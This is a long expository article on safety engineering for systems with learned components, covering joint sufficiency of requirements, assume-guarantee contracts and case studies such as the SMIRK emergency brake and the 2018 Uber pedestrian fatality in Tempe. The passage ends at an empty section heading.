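# Whether architectural, data and monitoring requirements can jointly imply a system safety objective

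## What it means for separate requirements to imply a safety objective

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft, an infusion pump or a car's brakes. Engineers usually begin with a safety objective, which is a claim about the whole system in its surroundings, often a limit on the number of harmful events per hour of use. They cannot build to that claim directly, so they break it down into requirements and assign these to different people. Each requirement is a narrower statement that a part of the system, or the work that goes into it, has to satisfy.

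Many such systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The requirements for these systems fall into three groups. Architectural requirements govern how engineers divide the system into parts, how they separate or duplicate those parts, and what passes between them. Data requirements govern what the training and test data must contain and how good they must be. Monitoring requirements govern what the system checks while it runs and what happens when a check fails. The three groups are jointly sufficient if, together with the stated assumptions about the world, they imply the safety objective. Joint sufficiency does not depend on whether anybody has met the requirements.

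### An emergency brake with a learned camera component

An automatic emergency brake stops the car when a collision is close. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) informally call such a brake safe if its activation prevents accidents in prescribed situations, up to some tolerable quantity. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians, and published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* with the safety case for its learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but its design is realistic enough to reason about.

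A radar tracks objects ahead, and a short program calculates the time to collision, assuming that both the car and the object keep their current motion. When that time falls below four seconds, the program sends the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data, and a set of hand-written rules screens out implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes only if the image passes these checks, and it then brakes at full force.

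The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a workshop. The system may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake when nobody is there, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver can usually compensate for the first by braking but cannot counteract ghost braking. Their top requirement covers both hazards by having the system brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

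No learned detector satisfies "if and only if" without exception, and this detector's performance requirements allow it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A usable safety objective therefore limits how often exceptions occur. For the brake, the objective can be that *within the operational design domain, the car strikes a pedestrian, or brakes hard with no pedestrian in its path, at most λ times per hour of driving*, where λ is a small rate that the maker and the regulator accept.

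Three requirements, each with a counterpart in SMIRK, can stand for the three groups:

- **Architectural.** Whenever the radar puts an object less than four seconds from collision, the camera component receives the current image. The car brakes only if that component reports a pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm.
- **Data.** The images for training and testing show every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.
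- **Monitoring.** A runtime monitor (a part that checks inputs, outputs or conditions during operation) compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image does not resemble them. The fallback, meaning the simpler or safer behaviour to which the system then switches, is to leave the braking to the driver.

### The form of the argument

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is supposed to achieve in the world. Its standard account of when requirements are sufficient comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave says the paper's framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete.

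The framework keeps three kinds of statement apart. A requirement R describes how people want the world to be because of the machine. A domain assumption D describes how the world is anyway, whatever the machine does. A specification S describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, where it reads sensors and sends signals. The engineers have finished when they can show

D, S ⊨ R

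which reads "D and S together entail R". After that, as *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) puts their view, what remains is largely the technical matter of implementing S.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) explains the formula with a lift. The customer wants the lift car to stop at the floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read some sensors. Facts about the lift shaft connect what the program does to what the customer wants. The sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor switches on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the mechanism wears and the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops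 almost four inches too high.

Jackson requires D and S to entail R, which is stronger than requiring "if D and S, then R" to be true. That implication might be true of this particular building because of some fact that nobody wrote down, in which case it is one more claim about the world. An entailment holds only if R follows from D and S with no further knowledge, so every fact the argument relies on has to be stated in D, where somebody can dispute or check it.

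Write A, T and M for the brake's architectural, data and monitoring requirements and O for its safety objective. Joint sufficiency is then

D, A, T, M ⊨ O

and the interesting question is what D has to contain. Grip is an obvious candidate. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. On dry asphalt, braking at 8 m/s², it needs roughly 24 metres to stop, so a four-second warning is ample. On packed snow, at 2 m/s², it needs about 95 metres and the warning comes too late. Borg and colleagues did check the four-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds, and any such calculation needs some figure for the road surface. The fallback brings in another assumption, that the driver is paying attention.

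T, the data requirement, is the hardest item on the list to fit into the formula. In the lift example, S describes behaviour (cut the motor when the sensor switches on), but T describes a collection of images. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a simulated emergency brake and counts the training data as part of S, along with the trained model, the decision thresholds and the control logic. That classification is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the argument. The fact that the training images included children at 40 metres implies nothing about what the network will do with a child at 40 metres, unless a further premise connects the data to the behaviour. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives one such premise. Since nobody can collect every possible input, safety depends on the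 component responding smoothly, so that an input between training examples gets an output between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble with that. By Jackson's rule, the argument should state the smoothness premise explicitly.

Contradictory premises also satisfy the formula trivially, because they entail any conclusion. An argument for joint sufficiency is therefore useful only if its assumptions and requirements can all hold at once in a real car on a real road.

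### Why a trace link is not an entailment

Safety engineers typically use a table to link each high-level requirement to the lower-level ones that contribute to it. An auditor can check that no row is empty, but a full table does not prove that the lower-level requirements imply the high-level ones.

Traceability links are much weaker than implication. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a definition of traceability as simply a relationship between a source and a target document, and contrasts it with a satisfaction argument, in which the specification and the domain knowledge must together be sufficient. Different kinds of links also have different meanings. In *UOOR* (2025), a test is linked to a requirement if passing the test is necessary, though possibly not sufficient, for the requirement to count as correctly implemented.

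SMIRK has a matrix of this sort between the requirements on its learned component and the requirements on its data. Borg and colleagues are candid about the marks in it: a mark means that the data requirement addresses the other requirement "at least partly". The 7% limit on missed pedestrians has a single mark in its row, against the requirement that the images show all types of pedestrian. Nobody could derive 7% from that, or any other figure. What the mark is good for is finding out what to look at again when one of the two requirements changes. (With learned components even this much can be hard to get, according to Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*.)

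More fundamentally, a link joins two items, while an entailment holds between a whole set of premises and a conclusion. Deleting the assumption about grip from the brake's documents leaves every link between its requirements in place, but the entailment no longer holds. *Correct-by-construction requirement decomposition* (2019) likewise requires the lower-level statements to refine the upper one together. It expresses this requirement using contracts, which pair what a component assumes with what it guarantees.

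### Compliance and joint sufficiency

People often confuse compliance, which is whether each part meets its requirement, with joint sufficiency, which is whether the safety objective would hold if every part met its requirement.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger et al., 2025) formally separates compliance from joint sufficiency. It defines a safety case as a tree of claims, in which each finished claim either rests directly on a piece of evidence or splits into subclaims g₁ to gₙ. Compliance means that the evidence is adequate for every claim that rests on it. Joint sufficiency means that at every split the subclaims together imply the parent claim g, (g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ g. The case supports its top claim if both conditions hold, and neither is enough alone. The definition assumes that somebody can always decide, yes or no, whether a piece of evidence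 is adequate, which is optimistic when the evidence is a test score for a neural network.

Sometimes the check for joint sufficiency is short and exact. To show that every member of a set has a property, an engineer may split the set into subsets and argue for each one separately. Murphy and colleagues prove this sound provided the subsets together cover the original set. For example, the claim might be that the brake's detector finds pedestrians of every type in the operational design domain, and the engineer might split it by type. SMIRK's simulator has eight types: six adults in various grades of office and casual dress, a child, and a construction worker. The split is complete inside the simulator because Borg and colleagues defined the domain's population from the simulator's own catalogue. That catalogue omits girls, female construction workers and wheelchair users, all of whom a car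 could meet on a real road. A team could comply fully by testing all eight figures perfectly, and further testing on those eight would not reveal that the split was too small.

Joint sufficiency is a property of the requirements themselves, so engineers can check for it, and find it missing, before anyone has built anything. The terms "verification" and "validation" do not quite cover this. As the National Academies use the words, verification means checking whether the components meet their specifications, and validation means checking whether the result is fit for its purpose.

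Suppose three teams work on the brake, and each honestly reports that its requirements are met. The architecture team feeds in artificial radar signals and confirms that images reach the camera component on time and that the car never brakes when the monitor has raised an alarm. The data team counts its images and finds every listed type of pedestrian at every distance. The monitoring team shows the anomaly detector cubes and cones, which are absent from the training data, and the detector rejects them.

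A man carrying a sheet of plywood then steps into the road. The radar registers him at three and a half seconds, and the detector classifies him as a pedestrian. The anomaly detector raises an alarm because the image is unlike anything in the training data. The fallback leaves the braking to the driver, who is looking at a phone.

No part broke a requirement. The monitor prevents ghost braking but causes the system to miss some pedestrians. Whether the total stays under λ depends on how often unusual-looking people cross the road and how often drivers look away. Neither figure appears in any of the three requirements, so a reviewer working through the checklist would have no item under which to raise the problem. Meeting the objective depends heavily on the domain assumption that a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian.

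When the entailment fails, part of the formula must change, and Bennaceur and colleagues tried the options. Their detector, trained on a general collection of photographs, consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brake, and it did badly in fog. Their model of the problem assumed that the pedestrian is visible but did not define "visible". One remedy is to change S. After further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to zero in clear weather. The evidence is thin, with between 5 and 25 simulated runs in most settings. Another remedy is to revise R, for instance by requiring only graded braking when the detector is unsure.

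The last option is to revise D, for example by declaring dense fog outside the operational design domain. This warrants caution because it can repair the entailment on paper without changing the car, and fog will still occur. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sensibly recommends relying on assumptions that the system can efficiently check while it runs, even if they are stronger than the argument strictly needs.

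A system can meet every requirement and still fail its safety objective, for several reasons. An assumption may be missing, such as that the road must provide enough grip. Parts may interact in unforeseen ways, as the detector and the monitor did in the case of the man with the plywood. Failures that the argument treats as independent may share a cause. For example, low sun can spoil the image for both the detector and the anomaly detector, because they use the same camera. And error rates measured in a simulator or on a test track may not hold where the car drives in operation.

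## Combining component guarantees with contracts

Once every component has a contract, engineers can calculate what the assembled system guarantees and which of the components' assumptions nobody has met.

Part of the appeal of contracts is that they help companies divide work with suppliers. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) describes a company that splits a product's specification into two contracts, builds one part itself and orders the other from a supplier. If the two contracts together imply the specification and each part satisfies its own contract, the product meets its specification, and the two firms need to exchange only contracts.

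### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where the assumption A is a condition on the component's surroundings and the guarantee G is a condition on the component's behaviour when A holds. Each condition is either true or false for each run of the system. The formulas below are slightly rearranged from *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026).

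A component satisfies its contract if every run makes this true:

A ⇒ G

A component satisfies its contract if it delivers the guarantee whenever its surroundings meet the assumption. If the assumption fails, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does.

Refinement is the relation that lets one contract stand in for another. C₁ refines C₂ if

(A₂ ⇒ A₁) ∧ ((A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂))

In words, C₁ must accept all the surroundings that C₂ accepts, and any component that satisfies C₁ must also satisfy C₂. A camera accurate to 1 m can therefore replace one accurate to 2 m, provided it works in the same light. A brake that stops the car sooner but needs warm tyres can't replace one that also works with cold tyres, because its assumption is stronger.

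Composition gives the contract of two components working together. Write H for (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂), which is the statement that both components satisfy their contracts. Then

C₁ ∥ C₂ = (H ⇒ (A₁ ∧ A₂), H)

In words, the pair guarantees that both contracts hold, and it assumes an environment in which both components' assumptions hold whenever both contracts do. The assumption, in the first slot, is written as an implication so that one component's guarantee can establish the other's assumption. The environment then has to ensure only what the guarantees don't establish.

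Incer and colleagues add that if a supplier replaces a component's contract with one that refines it, the new composite refines the old one. Nobody then has to repeat the argument for the whole system.

### A brake that keeps every contract and still hits the obstacle

Take a simplified emergency brake that triggers on distance rather than on time to collision. The car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and three components have these contracts:

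| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensing | Clear daylight | The measured distance is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Decision program | The measured distance is within 2 m of the true distance | The brake command goes out while the obstacle is still at least 35 m away |
| Brakes | The road is dry and the speed is at most 20 m/s | The car stops within 35 m of the command |

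The 35 m is the sum of two distances. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the 0.5 s the brakes take to respond. It then slows at 8 m/s². A car at speed v braking at rate a needs v²/2a to stop, which here is 400/16 = 25 m. Since the measured distance may be 2 m too long, the decision program has to brake when the measured distance is 37 m.

The sensing guarantee satisfies the decision program's assumption, so the combined contract doesn't need to include it. The remaining assumptions are clear daylight, a dry road and a speed of at most 20 m/s. Under those conditions, the car stops in time.

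Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 5 m/s². Braking takes 400/10 = 40 m and the delay adds 10 m, so the car needs 50 m to stop. If the command goes out at a true distance of 35 m, the car is 25 m from the obstacle when the brakes take hold. It reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 25) = √150, or about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

Every component met its contract. The sensing was accurate, and the command went out on time. The braking contract assumed a dry road, so it placed no condition on how the brakes behaved in the wet, and nothing established that the road would be dry.

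Applying the formulas reveals this problem. If the car maker's contract for the whole brake covers wet and dry roads, the composite must refine that contract, and it fails the first half of the refinement test because "any road" doesn't imply "dry road". The check works only if the brake supplier wrote the assumption down. If the supplier had tested only on a dry track and promised 35 m without conditions, the test would pass and the car would still crash. But the brakes would have broken their contract, so the supplier would clearly have to fix them.

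The designers can repair the argument in several ways. They can move the trigger to 52 m, but the car will then brake more often for people who would have left the lane in time. They can limit the car to about 16 m/s in the wet, since 35 m is enough at that speed. Or they can restrict the system's contract to dry roads, but this, like declaring fog outside the operational design domain, makes the argument valid without making the car safer.

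Assumptions like this one often go unstated even in research on formal guarantees. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime checking. In their account, a guarantee proved about a model carries over to a real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception also made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted, although a low count doesn't prove that assumptions are missing, since some of these systems may have had simple sensors.

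### When two components rely on each other

In the table above, reliance goes in only one direction, but control systems have many loops in which components rely on each other. A camera's distance estimate depends on the camera's angle to the road, so the sensing contract might assume that the car doesn't pitch forward sharply. The decision program can keep the braking smooth only if the distance estimate is right. Plain logic alone doesn't allow us to use each guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption and conclude that both hold. If A holds whenever B does, and B holds whenever A does, A and B could still both be false.

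Yet the reasoning sometimes works, and *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny programs to show when. The programs share the variables c and d, which both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

One program repeatedly copies d into c, and another copies c into d, with both variables starting at 0. The first guarantees that c always equals 0, assuming that d always does, and the second guarantees the reverse. The circular conclusion that both variables always equal 0 is correct. The programs still satisfy their contracts if "always equals 0" is replaced with "eventually equals 1", since each will copy a 1 if the other variable becomes 1. But the circular conclusion that both variables eventually equal 1 is false, because neither program writes a 1 unless the other does so first.

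The difference lies in how the two kinds of property fail. If "c always equals 0" is false, there is a first moment at which c took another value. Computer scientists call a property of this sort a safety property, whether or not anyone could get hurt. For such properties the circle unwinds into an argument step by step:

1. At the start, both variables are 0.
2. Suppose both have been 0 up to step n. Each program's assumption has then held up to step n, so each guarantee holds through step n + 1.
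3. By induction, both variables are 0 at every step.

The induction does not work for "eventually equals 1" because there is no first moment of failure. At every step, each program can still meet its guarantee later.

Step 2 relies on a stricter reading of contracts than A ⇒ G. Abadi and Lamport require a component to maintain its guarantee until after its assumption has failed. Two programs that both jumped from 0 to 1 at the same instant would satisfy the plain implications, because each one's assumption, judged over the whole run, is false. The composition formula remains sound in this case but doesn't help, because it leaves the pair with the assumption that at least one of c and d always stays at 0, which nothing outside the two programs can ensure.

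Abadi and Lamport also give an example in which circular reliance is useful. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. One process changes a only when a is larger, and the other changes b only when b is larger. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b and then subtracts the copy from a, which is correct only if b doesn't change in between. The second process leaves b unchanged while a is larger, and it relies on the first process to leave a unchanged while b is larger.

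For a car, two bounds such as "the distance error never exceeds 2 m" and "the car never pitches by more than 3 degrees" can support each other, provided that both hold at the start and neither component is the first to break its bound. Guarantees that something will eventually happen cannot support each other in this way. If one component guarantees that the car will move off once the alarm clears, and the other guarantees that the alarm will clear once the car moves off, both can meet their contracts even if the car never moves.

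### The assumptions behind a self-checking pair

The assumptions so far were known, and the question was who would discharge them. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) shows how a tool can help find assumptions that the designers haven't thought of. Its example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults.

A distributor copies each input x to two identical processors, which both compute the same function f(x). A checker compares the results and passes one on if they agree. If they differ, it raises a fault flag and the pair shuts down, so a higher-level system has to handle the fault. Rushby wanted to know whether the design had any weaknesses besides the obvious one, that both processors may fail and produce the same wrong answer.

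In the model, the distributor and both processors can deliver wrong values, but the checker is perfect, for simplicity. The model leaves f unspecified, except that equal inputs give equal outputs. Rushby added an ideal processor that never fails, only to supply correct answers. He set out to prove that whenever the fault flag is down, the pair's output equals the ideal processor's. He used a model checker, a program that searches the possible runs of a design for one that violates a property.

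Rushby started with no assumptions at all. The model checker returned a counterexample, Rushby added an assumption to exclude it, and the search began again. It ended after four assumptions:

- If both processors are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If the distributor sends different inputs to two healthy processors, their outputs differ.
- If the distributor sends different inputs and at least one processor is faulty, their outputs differ.
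- If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

The second assumption is the surprising one, because both processors are working perfectly. Suppose the pair decides whether to brake, with a trigger at 37 m, and the obstacle is 30 m away. The distributor sends 60 m to one processor and 80 m to the other. Both correctly compute "do not brake", the checker sees agreement, and the car carries on. (A distributor may be no more than a solder joint between two wires. Rushby points out that extra resistance there can lower the voltage, so that one processor reads a 1 and the other a 0.)

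Engineers often test an abstract design by replacing f with a simple function such as x + 1. That would have hidden the problem, because x + 1 never gives the same result for two different inputs.

The design no longer needs the assumption if each processor passes its input to the checker along with its output. Both processors are healthy in this scenario, so the checker receives 60 and 80, detects that they differ, and raises the flag.

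Rushby considered the first and third assumptions safe enough because they fail only when two faults coincide. That judgement depends on evidence that the faults have separate causes. Whoever uses the pair remains responsible for the fourth assumption, because if the distributor sends the same wrong value to both processors, everything after it agrees. Rushby likens the exercise to a search for hazards, in which each counterexample is a hazard and its negation is an assumption.

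### Computing the weakest assumption

The self-checking pair had one designer, but when separate suppliers write contracts, one supplier's guarantees seldom match another's assumptions. For example, the sensing supplier may describe the weather by visibility, while the brake supplier describes it by whether the road is dry. Rushby says it would take "good fortune or unusual prescience" for components developed without knowledge of each other to fit together.

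One alternative, which Rushby credits to Natarajan Shankar, is to design a component for an imagined ideal environment and later show that the component it actually interacts with refines that environment. This takes less foresight, but someone still has to invent a suitable one. A stronger alternative is to calculate the weakest assumption under which the component meets its guarantee.

The brake's weakest assumption can be calculated from the stopping distance. With the trigger at 37 m and an error of up to 2 m, the car has at least 35 m to stop. It travels 10 m during the delay, which leaves 25 m for braking. This requires 400/2a ≤ 25, so the road has to allow a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². That is a better assumption than "the road is dry", because a dry road covered in loose gravel could still allow less than 8 m/s², and a test driver can measure the deceleration. Even the weakest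 assumption may be impossible to meet. If the designers had set the trigger at 30 m, the car would need to decelerate at about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated this for a system with a learned component. In their example, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and a controller steers. The network is too large to verify, so they left it and the camera out and analysed the rest. For a subsystem M and a property P, they define the weakest assumption A_w by the condition that, for every possible other component N,

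M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A_w

They first check that the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway when the position estimates are perfect, which exposes any errors unrelated to perception. Their algorithm then adds an error state, which the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and works backwards to mark every situation in which no estimate could still prevent the error. The weakest assumption consists of the sequences of estimates that avoid the marked situations.

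Because of the "if and only if", the result is an exact requirement for any network. Proving that the real network meets it is infeasible, since that would require a mathematical model of the camera and of every change in the light. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use the assumption as a check during operation and as a source of requirements for training and testing. Because the aircraft has only estimates of its position in operation, they also compute an assumption in terms of the estimates alone. This version can be stricter, and so reject some sequences that would have been safe. Perception contracts, which bound a network's output state by state, are a related way to give a learned component a definite requirement.

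### Recent work on automation

Engineers have long had tools that check a decomposition they wrote. Calculating a new contract is harder, because the result should leave out signals that pass only between the components, even though those signals carry information. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that calculates the contract of a whole system or of a missing component. The tool handled logic and linear arithmetic but not properties that unfold over time. In October 2026, Narter and colleagues extended it to contracts about what holds at the start, what always holds, and what keeps recurring.

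The test case is an emergency brake. A supervisor classes an obstacle within 10 m as urgent, one between 10 and 15 m as a warning, and anything further away as clear. When the road is clear, it may still command low speeds, such as 1.6 m/s for an obstacle 16 m away. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. From the two contracts, the tool derived a new assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the road is clear.

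Since every distance above 15 m counts as clear, the combined contract assumes that the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 m away. A car driving up to a stationary obstacle can't avoid that range, because by the contracts' figures a car at least 20 m away will still be at least 15.5 m away one second later, which is one step in the model. The combined contract therefore doesn't cover the most ordinary approach to an obstacle. Most of the numbers are illustrative, so this is a flaw in a toy example, but engineers compose contracts to find flaws of this kind. Letting the vehicle accept commands from 1.5 m/s upwards would remove this one.

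The tool can also work in the other direction, calculating the missing supervisor's contract from the vehicle and a target for the whole system. This operation is called the quotient. The target limits travel in the next second to the current distance minus a 1 m margin, and the vehicle may exceed its commanded speed by 0.5 m/s. From these, the tool derived that the commanded speed in metres per second can be at most the distance in metres minus 1.5. Both calculations together took a median of 0.93 seconds.

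The results are sound but not always exact, so a calculated assumption may be stronger than the system needs. On small random problems with a non-trivial answer, the procedure for assumptions gave the exact answer 35.3% of the time, and the procedure for guarantees did so 78.6% of the time. Running time is the other limit. In one family of problems with yes/no signals, eliminating six internal signals took 27 seconds and eliminating eight took more than ten minutes. With real-valued signals, eliminating eight took less than a second.

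Other researchers have automated the proof that each component satisfies its contract. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split protocols for distributed databases into components and used an existing tool to search for a proof of each. For the two-phase commit protocol, the tool needed 34.82 seconds on the whole system and 30.43 seconds on the slowest of three components. The three searches took 52 seconds in total, so splitting the protocol saved time only because they ran in parallel. A protocol used at MongoDB provides better evidence for the approach. The tool failed on the whole protocol but succeeded on one of its three components. Dardik and Kang proved the other two by hand, and the three proofs came to 372 steps, compared with 1,686 for a proof of the undivided protocol. They also wrote the assumptions linking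 the components by hand, and describe automating that step as a significant research problem in its own right.

Language models may help write the contracts. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports on models that wrote contracts for short programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Between 66.7% and 81.1% of first attempts were sound under formal verification, and with ten attempts the rate rose to between 90.0% and 93.9%. A contract could pass the test cases and still be unsound. Even a sound contract may be too weak to be useful, and contracts for short programs don't need assumptions about physical conditions such as roads and weather.

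AI models can also write the proofs. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use contracts that hold with a certain probability. They wrote the proofs for a braking example by hand, which took significant time, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote those for a similarly complex drone example in a few minutes. An incorrect proof would have done no harm, because their tool generates each theorem from the contracts and the proof checker Lean checks each proof.

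No comparable checker exists for the assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using foundation models to draft contracts and identify missing assumptions, with independent checks on everything they produce. For the brake, a model could plausibly identify wet roads as a case nobody had considered, and a proof checker could confirm that a trigger at 52 m is enough when the road allows braking at 5 m/s². Engineers would still have to measure the roads in the operational design domain to find out how often they allow less than that.

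## How parts that meet their specifications can form an unsafe system

Contracts let engineers calculate the effects of the interactions they have written down, but accidents often come from other interactions. Rushby divides these into two classes. In the first, components affect each other along a pathway the designers did not foresee, as when one program writes into another program's memory. In the second, the designers know the pathway but something unforeseen travels along it, as when the distributor in the self-checking pair sends different numbers to the two processors. Rushby observes that engineers who predict a system's behaviour from its components succeed most of the time, which is good enough for a laptop that occasionally freezes but not for a property that must always hold.

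### Accidents in which no component failed

Nancy Leveson of MIT is a leading critic of the idea that reliable parts make a safe system. In *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) distinguishes accidents caused by failed components from "system accidents", which arise from interactions and can occur even when every component works.

She illustrates this with a chemical reactor under computer control. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after workers had added catalyst to the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow at its low setting. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Leaving the controls alone is sensible when a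 plant is running steadily, but here the flow of cooling water still had to increase.

The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed", and reports her view that safety is a problem of control rather than failure. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore starts with constraints on the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014) gives the example of the Bhopal pesticide plant, where the constraint was that the chemical MIC must never touch water. Engineers then ask how the plant, its operators and its managers together enforce the constraint.

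Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They call safety an emergent property, meaning one that is simple to state about the assembled system but needlessly complicated to state about its parts. They regard a model's benchmark scores and its robustness to altered inputs, which are properties of a component, as necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

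### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. Radar detected her first, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

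| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
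| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian throughout, and the system reported no faults. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lanes. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the observed motion of an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

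She was about 107 m away when the car first detected her. A car at that speed needs about 28 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², the maximum that Uber's software allowed. The car would have had plenty of room to stop if the software had predicted that she would cross.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

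The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 m away. Braking immediately would have cut the impact speed only from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h, because at the limit of 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h. The braking rules depended on the software recognising hazards early, and the rules for predicting paths made that unlikely for anyone whose classification kept changing.

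The Volvo's own automatic emergency brake could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

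The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash while her phone streamed a television show. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that simplified logging, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers could check on operators through a camera facing the driver's seat, but they rarely did.

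Each choice relied on another part of the system. Discarding an object's history does little harm if the classifier soon reaches a stable classification. Suppressing the brakes for a second and switching off the factory brake are both defensible if somebody is watching the road. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. So the safety argument relied on the operator's vigilance, which the software's usual good performance tended to reduce.

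Uber's staff knew that people cross the road away from crosswalks, but the design of the path predictor did not account for it. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training used motorised dummies to prepare them for it.

This is an imperfect example of an accident in which nothing failed. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone at the wheel. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors.

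After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It moved its radars to other frequencies and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes, so that the factory system could stay on. Several of these repairs changed what one part could rely on another to do. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

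### Reusing a part in a different setting

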